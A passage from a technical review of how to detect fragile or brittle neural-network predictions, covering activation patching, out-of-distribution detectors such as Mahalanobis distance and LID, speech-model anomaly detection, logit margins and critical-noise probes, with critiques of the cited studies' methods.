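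In all three models they tested, the two predictions diverged earlier when the alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one. On Mistral-7B, the predictions diverged at layer 9.1 on average for these problems, compared with 11.6 for the others. The averages were 13.0 and 14.7 on Llama-3-8B, and 17.2 and 19.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. These differences are statistically significant but too small to identify individual failures. The layer of first divergence had an AUROC of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.61 on the three models, respectively.

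Han and colleagues got somewhat better results on two of the models with their cascading amplification index, which is the share of steps, from the first divergence to the last layer, at which the gap between the two predictions widens. Its AUROC was 0.68 on Mistral, 0.59 on Llama-3 and 0.56 on Qwen2.5. Even these figures may overstate the hidden layers' predictive value, because the index includes the output, where a changed answer is a gap by definition.

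The flip rates in this experiment are surprisingly high. Llama-3-8B went from right to wrong on 33.5% of the problems after these trivial edits. In tests by Labiosa and colleagues, the same model lost only 10% to 13% of its correct answers to mistyped characters. Differences in prompts or scoring could explain part of the gap. For example, an early version of Labiosa and colleagues' test cut solutions off after 100 tokens and treated the unfinished ones as empty. When they allowed 512 tokens, the result for the same modified model changed from an apparent improvement of 7.3 percentage points to a loss of 3.5.

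The strongest evidence against displacement as a measure of fragility comes from comparing models. Labiosa and colleagues inserted characters, swapped neighbouring ones or hit adjacent keys, and measured the cosine divergence in the last layer. It was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5, so Llama-3 moved more than four times as far. Yet Llama-3 was more robust, keeping 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean problems, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%. Part of the reason may be that cosine divergences from two models have no common scale. The comparison leaves open whether displacement works within a single model, but it rules out applying one model's alarm threshold to another.

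Different kinds of perturbation are also hard to rank by displacement. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured CKA between clean and altered Wikipedia passages in every layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Random character changes and typos lowered CKA the most, while shuffling a stretch of tokens left it fairly high. Character errors also changed the model's continuations the most. But random token replacements raised negative log-likelihood, the penalty for low probabilities, more than character errors did. With 30% of the units altered, the penalty rose from 3.9 to 8.6 for random tokens and to 7.2 for random characters.

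Chan and colleagues point out that some of the drop in CKA is an artefact. A wrong character can split a word into several tokens and shift all later words out of position, so CKA compares the vectors of different words. Replacing or shuffling tokens keeps the positions aligned. They also removed the five units with the greatest variance in each layer so that these would not dominate the score.

Their best-controlled comparison supports the second premise. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in a passage, choosing each new token to do as much damage as possible, and then put random tokens in the same places. The chosen tokens raised the penalty to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for the random ones, and also lowered CKA further, which means the more harmful change moved the hidden layers more. Displacement may therefore be a reasonable guide to damage on average, among perturbations of one kind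 in one model, but a poor guide for individual inputs.

### Where restoring the clean state helps

A perturbation can change a layer's hidden states a great deal without that change causing the model's error. Activation patching tests whether it does. An experimenter runs the model on a clean problem and stores its hidden states, then runs it on a perturbed version that it gets wrong. At one layer, the experimenter replaces the perturbed hidden states with the stored clean ones and runs the remaining layers. If the model now answers correctly, restoring that layer was enough to correct the error. Repeating this for every layer shows where restoration helps most.

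As controls, Labiosa and colleagues replaced the hidden states at all layers at once to get a ceiling, and replaced them with random noise to get a floor. They treated the results as reliable only if the ceiling was at least 80%. Phi-3.5 reached 100% on 50 problems and Llama-3 reached 90% on 100, but the other three models reached at most 60% to 67%. Misaligned tokens may explain the lower ceilings, since a clean vector for one word can replace the vector for another. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem in their patching experiments by using only perturbations that don't change the number of tokens.

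In the two reliable cases, restoring early layers worked best (layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3), although other layers had moved more. Restoring a layer tended to help less the more it had moved. Across layers, Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.88 between divergence and recovery in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Because neighbouring layers behave so similarly, Labiosa and colleagues calculate that the layers of one model provide only three to five independent observations. Among the models that failed the reliability test, Mistral had a similar correlation of −0.75, but Qwen2.5-7B's was near zero and Gemma-2-9B's was +0.39.

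Part of the negative correlation may also follow from how patching works. Restoring clean hidden states at layer 1 makes the hidden states in all the layers above it clean too. A patch at layer 30 leaves the hidden states in the 29 layers below it disturbed, and the model uses those states again for each further word of its solution. Recovery should therefore decline with depth for almost any perturbation. Divergence in Llama-3 increases with depth, so it would correlate negatively with recovery even if nothing else connected them. Phi-3.5 is harder to explain because its disturbance is supposed to be large in the early layers, where patching also works best. The correlation makes sense only if the initial spike ends within a layer or so and divergence then rises again.

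The result is less clear in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, which passed the reliability test at 85%. Patching a single layer rescued an average of 73% of the failed problems when that layer was in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third. Layer 23 of 48 was the best. But random patches rescued 20.5%, so some of the recovery did not come from restoring the right information.

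The outcome of patching depends heavily on the procedure. Han and colleagues patched only the token positions where the original and altered problems differed. This corrected 43 of 60 failures on Llama-3, 3 of 60 on Mistral and none of 60 on Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that failures pass through a narrow bottleneck in Llama-3 and spread over redundant pathways in the other two. But the high recovery in the larger Qwen2.5 model suggests that the choice of what to patch may explain some of the difference between models.

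Labiosa and colleagues also looked for the layers where a learned repair would work. They attached small trainable additions, called adapters, to about five neighbouring layers at a time and trained them on perturbed problems. Adapters in the early layers made the answers slightly worse, although they should have helped most if patching had pointed to the right place for a repair. Adapters in the middle layers did the most harm, with a drop of up to 7.8 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B. Only adapters near the output avoided losses on the three models with usable results, and the largest gain was 1.1 points.

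Their explanation is that an adapter, unlike a patch, also changes how the model processes clean inputs, and an early change affects every later layer. They confirmed that adapters in early layers disturbed the representations of clean problems most. The layers that a perturbation moves, the layers where restoration helps and the layers that tolerate a repair are therefore largely different. None of these three sets of layers shows where best to look for a warning. Comparing failing and surviving problems is a more direct way to find that place, and it points to the deep layers.

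### How early layers change during training

Displacement also depends on how long a network has trained. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured CKA between an image classifier's representations of clean and corrupted images at successive stages of training. In the shallow layers, similarity was highest early on and then declined steadily, more so for severe corruptions. In deeper layers it fluctuated without a clear trend. An estimate of the information shared by the clean and corrupted features gave a similar result.

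To find out whether this decline matters, they intervened in the training of the image classifier ResNet-50. Freezing the shallow layers early in training while the rest continued to learn raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the shallow layers to an earlier state partway through training, then letting them change only slowly, raised it to 43.1%. In several other set-ups, the same interventions lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points.

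This supports the claim that instability in the early layers contributes to brittleness better than a correlation would. There is weaker support for Yang and colleagues' argument that those layers first learn robust features and then lose them. In a smaller network, they got slightly better results the earlier they froze the shallow layers, right back to freezing them before training, when the layers had random weights and had learned nothing. Freezing may help mainly by keeping these layers from adapting too closely to clean images.

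The decline means that the normal amount of displacement changes as training continues, so an engineer who retrains a model would have to measure it again before judging whether a new disturbance is unusually large.

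## Recognising unfamiliar activations without a clean copy of the input

Path agreement, cosine divergence and CKA all require the clean version of an input, which is rarely available once a network is in use. Operators can instead measure how unfamiliar an input is by comparing its activations with stored activations from the training data. Researchers usually call this task out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), methods differ mainly in how they outline the region that familiar activations occupy.

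### Nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for training examples that the network processed in a similar way. At each layer, their method finds the k training inputs whose activations are closest to those of the new input, and records their labels. For each possible answer j, it then counts the neighbours in all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity:

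α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|,

where Ω_λ is the list of neighbours' labels in layer λ. Suppose that the method finds five neighbours in each of three layers, and that five, four and three of them are 7s. The nonconformity of the answer "7" is then 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

To judge whether 3 is a lot, the method uses calibration images, which are labelled images held back from training. It computes the nonconformity of each one's correct label and collects the results in a set A. The p-value of answer j is the share of calibration images that conform no better than the new input:

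pⱼ(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|.

The answer with the highest p-value becomes the prediction, and this p-value is its credibility. If 200 of 1,000 calibration images have a nonconformity of 3 or more, the credibility of "7" is 0.2, provided that no other digit has a higher p-value. On MNIST digits, these predictions were almost as accurate as the network's own output (99.1% compared with 99.2%).

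Papernot and McDaniel reason that when a network makes a mistake, some layer must have moved the representation from the right class towards the wrong one. Neighbours in earlier layers should still have the right label, and the disagreement lowers the credibility. But the method counts labels and ignores distances, so an input far from all training data can have high credibility if its nearest neighbours happen to share a label.

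In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) take the vector h from the last hidden layer, scale it to length 1, and measure its distance to the k-th nearest of the training vectors, which are scaled in the same way. They treat an input as unfamiliar if this distance is above a threshold. The method assumes very little about the shape of the familiar region, but it has to keep many training vectors in memory.

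### Distance to class means

A more compact record consists of one average vector per class and a single description of the spread around these averages. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean activation vector μ_c of each class c. They then compute a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the activations vary around their class mean in each direction. The novelty of a representation h is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

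M(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where activations normally vary a lot. For example, a layer might have two independent units with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A representation that differs from the mean by 5 in only the first unit has a score of (5/10)² = 0.25, while one that differs by 5 in only the second has a score of (5/1)² = 25.

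Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set so that 95% of the familiar photographs passed, the score from the last hidden layer alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, while a weighted sum of scores from many layers detected 91.5%. Earlier layers therefore contained useful information that the last one had lost. However, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MM++* that fitting the weights requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which biases the detector towards that kind of input.

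The Mahalanobis distance suits classes whose activations form Gaussian clouds (bell curves in many dimensions) of the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many image models the lengths of the activation vectors vary much more than this pattern allows. Images with short vectors look familiar to the detector whatever they show, and plain single-colour images often have short vectors. With one model, the detector failed on 14 of 17 kinds of simple artificial image, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of the images of that kind as familiar. Scaling all vectors to length 1 before computing the means and covariance reduced the number of failures to zero.

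### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another family of detectors looks at how the neighbours are arranged. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the distance from one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate thus reveals the number of dimensions, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies this idea to the surroundings of a single point. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of the point, then

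LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r),

and the LID of the point is the limit of this value as r shrinks to zero. With only a finite number of examples, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, it is 15. The second pattern is typical of a point off to one side of the data, with no close neighbours and many at nearly the same distance. LID therefore tends to be higher for unfamiliar activations, but it depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged.

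Ma and colleagues used LID to recognise adversarial images. For each image, they estimated LID at every layer relative to a random batch of 100 normal images. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to separate adversarial images from the rest using these estimates. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 across five kinds of attack and three image collections.

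The test also included images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial change. Ma and colleagues treated these as normal because a network ought to tolerate noise. At the output layer, noisy and clean photographs had nearly the same LID scores, so LID there measured something other than the size of the change. But a detector trained this way learns to accept noisy images as normal, so it would be a poor choice for warning that noise is about to cause errors.

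Carrara, Falchi and colleagues measure an image's distance to fixed reference points in each layer of the network. They found that these distances tend to change from layer to layer in an unusual way for adversarial images. All such detectors can fail on inputs that someone has chosen with the detector in mind, a case that Carrara and colleagues left for later work.

### Rare cluster paths

Cluster paths can also serve as a novelty detector, because an input's path may be rare among the training images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler built the paths differently for this purpose. They reduced each layer's activations to six numbers: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and vector length. In place of k-means, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to these summaries. This is a weighted sum of K Gaussian clouds, which gives a summary φ the probability density

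p(φ) = Σₖ πₖ N(φ; μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the weight of cloud k, and μₖ and Σₖ are its centre and spread. The layer's entry in the path is the number of the cloud that most probably produced φ.

The detector has two thresholds. The first is a floor for each cloud, set at a low percentile of the log-densities of the training images assigned to it. If a new image falls below the floor, the layer's entry becomes −1. The second applies to the whole path γ. Its rarity is measured by

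p(γ) = (number of training images with path γ) / N,

where N is the number of training images, and the detector raises an alarm if this share is below a limit ε. With 10,000 training images and an ε of 0.001, it would flag any path that fewer than ten of them followed. In the published algorithm, training paths appear never to contain a −1, so a single one would be enough to trigger the alarm.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this detector on networks for celebrity faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, each with seven collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.97 for all three networks. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones. (The paper calls these false positives, but to an operator they are missed alarms.) Deep k-Nearest Neighbors accepted between 38% and 84% of unfamiliar images.

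This result warrants caution. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using images from one of the seven test collections, a large random one. Many of the unfamiliar images were also very different from the familiar ones, such as house numbers or pure noise shown to a network for faces. None of the seven collections contained the noisy and rotated faces from the path-agreement experiment, so the result doesn't show whether paths become rare as a network approaches failure.

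The scoring also rewards unnecessary alarms. STL-10, one of the datasets treated as unfamiliar to the CIFAR-10 network, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Flagging an STL-10 image of an aeroplane counted as a success even if the network had recognised the aeroplane correctly.

### Results on recent benchmarks

Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 models trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it missed. Hossain and colleagues compared detectors on several image models, and the AUROC figures below are for their main one, ViT-B/16. The first AUROC column is for images of other subjects. The last two are for altered or newly collected images of the same 1,000 classes, with a training set in which some classes have far fewer examples than others.

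| Detector | Missed, average of 44 models | AUROC, other subjects | AUROC, corrupted images | AUROC, new photographs of the same classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 48.9% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length 1 | 34.9% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MM++ | not tested | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Scaling the vectors clearly helps the Mahalanobis detector and makes its results less dependent on the model. Across the 44 models, the share of missed images ranged from 19.7% to 95.5% without scaling and from 17.7% to 52.5% with it. Even so, the average detector in this strongest group missed about a third of the unfamiliar images. The 6% to 7% missed using rare paths is not comparable, because many of the unfamiliar images in these benchmarks resemble the familiar ones much more closely. Neither benchmark includes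 path rarity or LID.

Hossain and colleagues propose MM++, a detector that joins the vectors of the last hidden layer and one earlier layer and computes a single Mahalanobis distance for the combination. It can therefore detect an input whose vectors look normal in each layer separately but are unusual together. On corrupted images, however, joining the layers raised the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.76. Adding Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a more stable way of estimating the covariance matrix, raised it to 0.84. The neighbour-based detector did poorly here, perhaps because the rare classes provide few neighbours.

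Corrupted images are the case closest to brittleness, but the benchmark counts every corrupted image as a positive, including those the model still classifies correctly. An AUROC of 0.84 therefore measures how well the detector recognises corruption, not how well it predicts errors. Testing whether it predicts errors requires measuring activations and errors on the same inputs.

### GRIDS: speech under noise and attack

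Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. Their framework, GRIDS, uses LID to study WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two speech models trained on unlabelled recordings. Each model has 12 layers, every layer produces 768 activations per short frame of sound, and an added output stage turns these into text.

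The study used 918 clean recordings of people reading aloud, each 5 to 10 seconds long, and tested five ways of disturbing them. Three, labelled benign in the study, were Gaussian noise, the babble of a crowd, and a single competing talker. The other two were adversarial attacks. The MSE attack maximised the change in the last hidden layer, and the other maximised the CTC loss, a standard penalty for wrong transcriptions.

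Each disturbance came at five signal-to-noise ratios. For a recording x and a disturbance δ, this ratio is 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels. At 0 dB the disturbance is as strong as the speech, and at 40 dB its amplitude is a hundredth of the speech's.

To measure the activations, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues pooled the frames of all recordings with the same disturbance, estimated the LID of each frame, and averaged over frames and layers. Subtracting the value for clean speech gives the LID shift. They measured failure by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It was 0.04 for clean speech. These are the results for WavLM, with the LID shift first and the rise in word error rate second:

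| Signal-to-noise ratio | Competing talker | Babble | Gaussian noise | MSE attack | CTC attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 4.63 / 1.00 | 3.50 / 0.72 | 1.67 / 0.04 | 16.03 / 0.94 | 10.51 / 0.84 |
| 10 dB | 2.98 / 0.46 | 1.88 / 0.11 | 1.67 / 0.04 | 12.02 / 0.83 | 5.71 / 0.46 |
| 20 dB | 1.49 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.01 | 1.10 / 0.01 | 6.71 / 0.47 | 3.42 / 0.20 |
| 30 dB | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 | 2.23 / 0.14 | 2.23 / 0.08 |
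| 40 dB | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.00 | 1.71 / 0.04 | 1.42 / 0.03 |

Within each column, the shift and the errors generally fall together as the disturbance gets weaker. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues take this as evidence that LID could help monitor speech recognition without correct transcripts. But both depend on the strength of the disturbance, so they would fall together even if the shift carried no information about failure beyond that strength.

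Disturbances that produce similar shifts can do very different amounts of harm. A competing talker at 0 dB produces a shift of 4.63 and raises the error rate by 1.00, or about one additional error for every word spoken. The CTC attack at 10 dB produces a larger shift, 5.71, but raises the error rate by only 0.46. A competing talker at 10 dB does the same harm as that attack with about half the shift. An alarm set at a shift of 5 would therefore detect the CTC attack at 10 dB but miss the more harmful competing talker at 0 dB.

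LID separated attacks from benign noise most clearly in the early layers, where it stayed raised under attack even at 30 to 40 dB. Under benign noise at these levels, it returned close to its clean value, especially in the later layers. In an image network, however, Ma and colleagues had found that adversarial images stood out only in the last few layers, so no single depth works best for LID in all networks.

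### A detector of change

GRIDS also includes a detector for single recordings. It computes 12 LID values for each recording, one per layer, and uses logistic regression to separate attacked recordings from those with benign noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio. All versions of a recording were in either the training set or the test set, so the detector could not benefit from having seen the same sentence before. The AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 across both models, both attacks and all five noise levels.

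These are good results for detecting attacks, but they don't carry over to detecting failures. On WavLM, the detector reached 0.98 for the MSE attack at 40 dB, although only 3% of these attacks succeeded, meaning they raised the error rate by at least 0.2, to 0.3 or more. In nearly all the attacks it detected, the model therefore still transcribed the recording fairly well.

The opposite problem occurs at 0 dB, where the AUROC was 1.00 for both models and both attacks. The benign recordings in this test included those with a competing talker, and the transcripts of those recordings were useless. The test counted a detector as correct if it raised no alarm for them, although a user deciding whether to trust a transcript would have needed one.

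The lowest AUROC, 0.78, is listed for the MSE attack on wav2vec 2.0, but it probably belongs to the CTC attack, with the two columns swapped. At 10 dB, the MSE attack raised this model's error rate by 0.90, yet the detection results list a success rate of only 33%. The CTC attack raised it by 0.23, with a listed success rate of 100%. If the columns were swapped, the MSE attack was easier to detect in both models, and the reported difference between the models disappears.

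### How far the speech results reach

The Gaussian noise in GRIDS was much weaker than its labels suggest. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues scaled babble and competing speech to the intended strength, but they gave the Gaussian noise a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 and reduced it only if it exceeded a cap. This explains why the WavLM results for 0 dB and 10 dB are identical. The small rise in errors shows that the model tolerates faint noise, but it doesn't show how loud noise would affect the model.

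The size of the LID shift depends partly on how they chose the number of neighbours, k. For each disturbance they tried several values of k, kept those with a shift close to the largest, and from these chose the one with the most even shift across layers. This favours large shifts and can distort comparisons. In wav2vec 2.0 at 0 dB, babble has a larger shift than the CTC attack (7.51 against 6.21), but the order reverses when k is fixed at 50 for both (5.88 against 9.57). The mismatch between shift and harm does not depend on this choice, however. In WavLM at 0 dB with k fixed at 50, the competing talker causes more errors than the CTC attack but has a smaller shift (4.85 against 11.30).

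The error rates are also doubtful, because all 15 figures for benign noise are identical in the two models to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since only WavLM's training included overlapping speech. One model's results may have been entered for both, in which case the evidence linking LID to errors under benign noise comes from only one model.

The error analysis also pools frames, so each entry in the table describes 918 recordings together. It can't show whether, among recordings with the same babble, those with the highest LID have the worst transcripts, which is what an alarm for single inputs would need. The neighbours of each frame also come from recordings with the same disturbance, and the shift is measured against the same recordings without it. An operator who receives one noisy recording has neither the other disturbed recordings nor a clean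 copy. If the 12-value detector finds its neighbours in the same way, its results may also be better than a monitor in use could achieve.

### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

A network can correctly classify an input that is far from the training data if the input differs in a direction that does not affect the answer. It can also misclassify an input that looks familiar because it lands among the training examples of the wrong class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) provides evidence that the Mahalanobis score has little to do with classification. A version that ignores the classes detected unfamiliar images as well as the original did.

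Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, found clear cases of both mismatches in radar images. They trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten kinds of military vehicle, using simulated images with heavy random noise. For each new image, they measured the distance from its last hidden representation to the nearest one from the training distribution. They set the distance threshold to flag about 1% of images like those used in training. They examined four of the networks, A to D, in detail.

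Network D shows that a network can be right about inputs it flags as unfamiliar. Given 1,345 simulated images without the added noise, it flagged 1,218 as unfamiliar, and its answers were correct for 93.2% of those. The images probably looked unfamiliar in part because they lacked the noise the network was trained on. Rejecting every flagged image would have discarded more than 1,100 correct answers.

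Network A is an example of a network misclassifying inputs that look familiar. Of 1,345 real radar images, 939 passed as familiar, and the network misclassified about 223 of them. Novelty was still somewhat useful, since 48% of the flagged images were wrong compared with 24% of the others, but the alarm would have caught only about 194 of the 417 errors.

The link was also weak across all 50 networks. On the real images, networks in which more of the images produced familiar activations tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.36. On three other sets of radar images, Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation.

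All four networks flagged a larger share of the noise-free simulated images as novel (48–92%) than of the real ones (16–32%), yet they were more accurate on the simulated images (91–99% correct, compared with 69–87%). An engineer who used the share of flagged images to decide which set needed attention would have chosen the one that the networks handled better.

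## How much more disturbance a representation can bear

Fragility depends on how much further a representation can move before the answer changes. Neither displacement nor novelty measures this distance, but in the last hidden layer a short formula gives it.

### Distance to the boundary

The readout of the last hidden layer is linear. Each class j has a weight vector wⱼ and a constant bⱼ, and its logit is zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ. The representations for which two classes tie form a flat surface, and the distance from h to the tie between the chosen class i and a rival j is

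dᵢⱼ(h) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

The smallest of these distances is the length of the shortest change to h that flips the answer. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) that the logit margin is proportional to this distance only if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Otherwise, the nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. For example, if the runner-up trails by 2 and its weight difference has length 1, its boundary is 2 away, but a third class that trails by 3 with a weight difference of length 3 has a boundary only 1 away.

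Suppose there are two classes, the margin is 2, and the weight difference has length 1, so the distance d to the boundary is 2. Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every activation moves the representation towards or away from the boundary by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ. The answer flips with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This probability is 2.3% at σ = 1 and 15.9% at σ = 2.

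If four units carry the same value, each with independent noise, and the readout takes their average, averaging halves the noise. With σ = 2, the answer again flips only 2.3% of the time. The formula gives the same result. Each unit has a weight of 1/4, so the weight difference has length 1/2 and the distance is 2 divided by 1/2, or 4. The margin is still 2, but the representation can bear twice as much noise, so fragility depends on redundancy as well as margin.

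This protection works only against noise that differs between the units. If fog lowers all four values by 2, the average also falls by 2 and the margin disappears, as it would with a single unit. A test that uses independent noise can therefore overestimate how well a network withstands real perturbations.

### From the hidden layer back to the input

Earlier layers may amplify or damp a small change to the input, so a distance in a hidden layer doesn't directly give a distance in the input. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves that how far the input can move without changing the model's answer depends on the margin, which is the gap between the top two logits, divided by the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the logits can change near that input. For example, two images might both have a margin of 2, but the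 margin can shrink by up to 1 per unit of input change for the first image and by up to 4 for the second. The first image's answer is then safe for input changes up to 2, and the second's only up to 0.5.

Computing this rate exactly is impractical for large networks, so Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit margin alone is good enough. They took 32 image classifiers, all trained on adversarial examples, and used an attack to estimate the smallest pixel change that flips the classifier's answer for each of 10,000 test images. In 30 of the models, ranking the images by logit margin gave much the same order as ranking them by the size of this change (Kendall's τ of 0.68 to 0.85). The margin could also be used to detect images for which an attacker could flip the answer by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. But catching 95% of these vulnerable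 images meant also flagging 12% to 33% of the others.

In the remaining two models, the AUROC was only 0.67 and 0.83. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the input distance from the last hidden layer, which raised the AUROC to 0.88 and 0.94. In these models, the hidden layer contained information that the logit margin did not capture about how much more perturbation an input could bear.

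The study tests perturbed inputs directly, but its scope is narrow. An attacker can flip nearly every answer of an ordinarily trained network, so such a network would have few robust images to distinguish from the vulnerable ones. The study also starts from clean test images and measures worst-case changes, so it leaves open whether the margin of an already foggy image shows how much more fog the network can tolerate.

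### How movement and margin fit together

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, connect the margin to displacement, measured here in the logits. If Δ is the change in the vector of logits, an answer can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

For the prediction to flip, the winning logit's fall and a rival's rise must add up to the margin. The smallest displacement that does this splits the change equally between the two logits. With a margin of 3, the winner falls by 1.5 and the rival rises by 1.5, a displacement of 3/√2, or about 2.12. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves a matching limit for individual logits, which is that the prediction holds as long as each moves by less than half the margin.

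Displacement alone is a poor guide to failure, partly because a large displacement doesn't always change the answer. For example, a displacement of 10 may leave the answer unchanged if it raises the top two logits equally or affects only classes that were never close to being chosen.

Kalita and Singh use the inequality to build a guarantee that needs no labels. They apply six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, to calibration images and record √2 times the largest logit displacement for each image. With 999 images and a tolerated risk of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. They certify a new image, without perturbing it, if its clean margin is above the threshold. The guarantee held in all 84 test runs, which checked it by perturbing the test images.

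The guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It ensures that at most 5% of all images are both certified and flipped, so if only 10% of images are certified, up to half of those could flip without violating it. It also assumes that new images and their perturbations resemble the calibration set, which may stop being true when a camera is used in unexpected weather.

The same study suggests that displacement adds little once the margin is known. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of the logit displacement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. However, that result concerns errors on clean images, and Kalita and Singh found that stability checks helped under some kinds of noise and attack.

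### Critical noise

In earlier layers the readout is no longer linear, and there is no simple formula for the distance to the boundary. Researchers can still add noise to the activations and see when something breaks. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, does this with a linear probe that reads one property from a layer's activations. The critical noise of layer ℓ is

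σ*_ℓ = min {σ : A(h_ℓ + ε) < 0.6}, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where A is the probe's accuracy. The property has two possible values, so guessing gives 0.5. The original test tried noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recorded 10 if the probe survived them all.

Because the probe is linear, critical noise can be calculated from the distances described above. If every example lies at distance d on the correct side of the probe's boundary, accuracy under noise is Φ(d/σ), which drops to 0.6 when σ is about 3.9 times d. The single unit in the earlier example, with a distance of 2, would have a critical noise of 7.9, and the four-unit version would have a critical noise of 15.8. The test would record 10 for both, because its scale is coarse and stops at 10, so it would miss the twofold increase in critical noise from redundancy. A later version of the test added levels of 30 and 100.

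Critical noise describes a layer and a set of examples rather than individual inputs, so an engineer could use it to compare models or layers but not to flag a particular sentence.

### After accuracy levels off

Reblitz-Richardson applied the test to OLMo-2, an open language model with a billion weights, using 37 copies saved during the first 36,000 steps of training. The probes had to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Their accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 94.2% by step 4,000 and rose only to 95.3% by step 36,000. Over the same period, mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7.

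Most of the apparent fourfold increase in fragility, which had no effect on accuracy, came from the size of the activations. Noise of 0.1 disrupts activations that are typically 0.13 far more than activations that are typically 1. To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson divided each layer's activations by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation), retrained the probes and repeated the test. Critical noise then barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0. On a harder set of sentences, in which someone lies either to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 before the correction and rose slightly, from 4.1 to 5.9, after it.

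Normalisation matters just as much when comparing layers. At step 36,000, the late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as the early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. After normalisation, the ratio was about two. Even that may not reflect a difference in fragility, because noise that is equal in every direction can affect two layers differently if their activations are spread differently across those directions.

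So the paper's best-known result, that fragility keeps changing after accuracy levels off, mostly disappears in its own control. The stronger evidence comes from comparing three training texts. Reblitz-Richardson took the copy of the model saved at step 1,000 and trained it further on fairy tales and fables, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin.

| Further training | Probe accuracy | Layers with reduced critical noise | Mean critical noise |
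|---|---|---|---|
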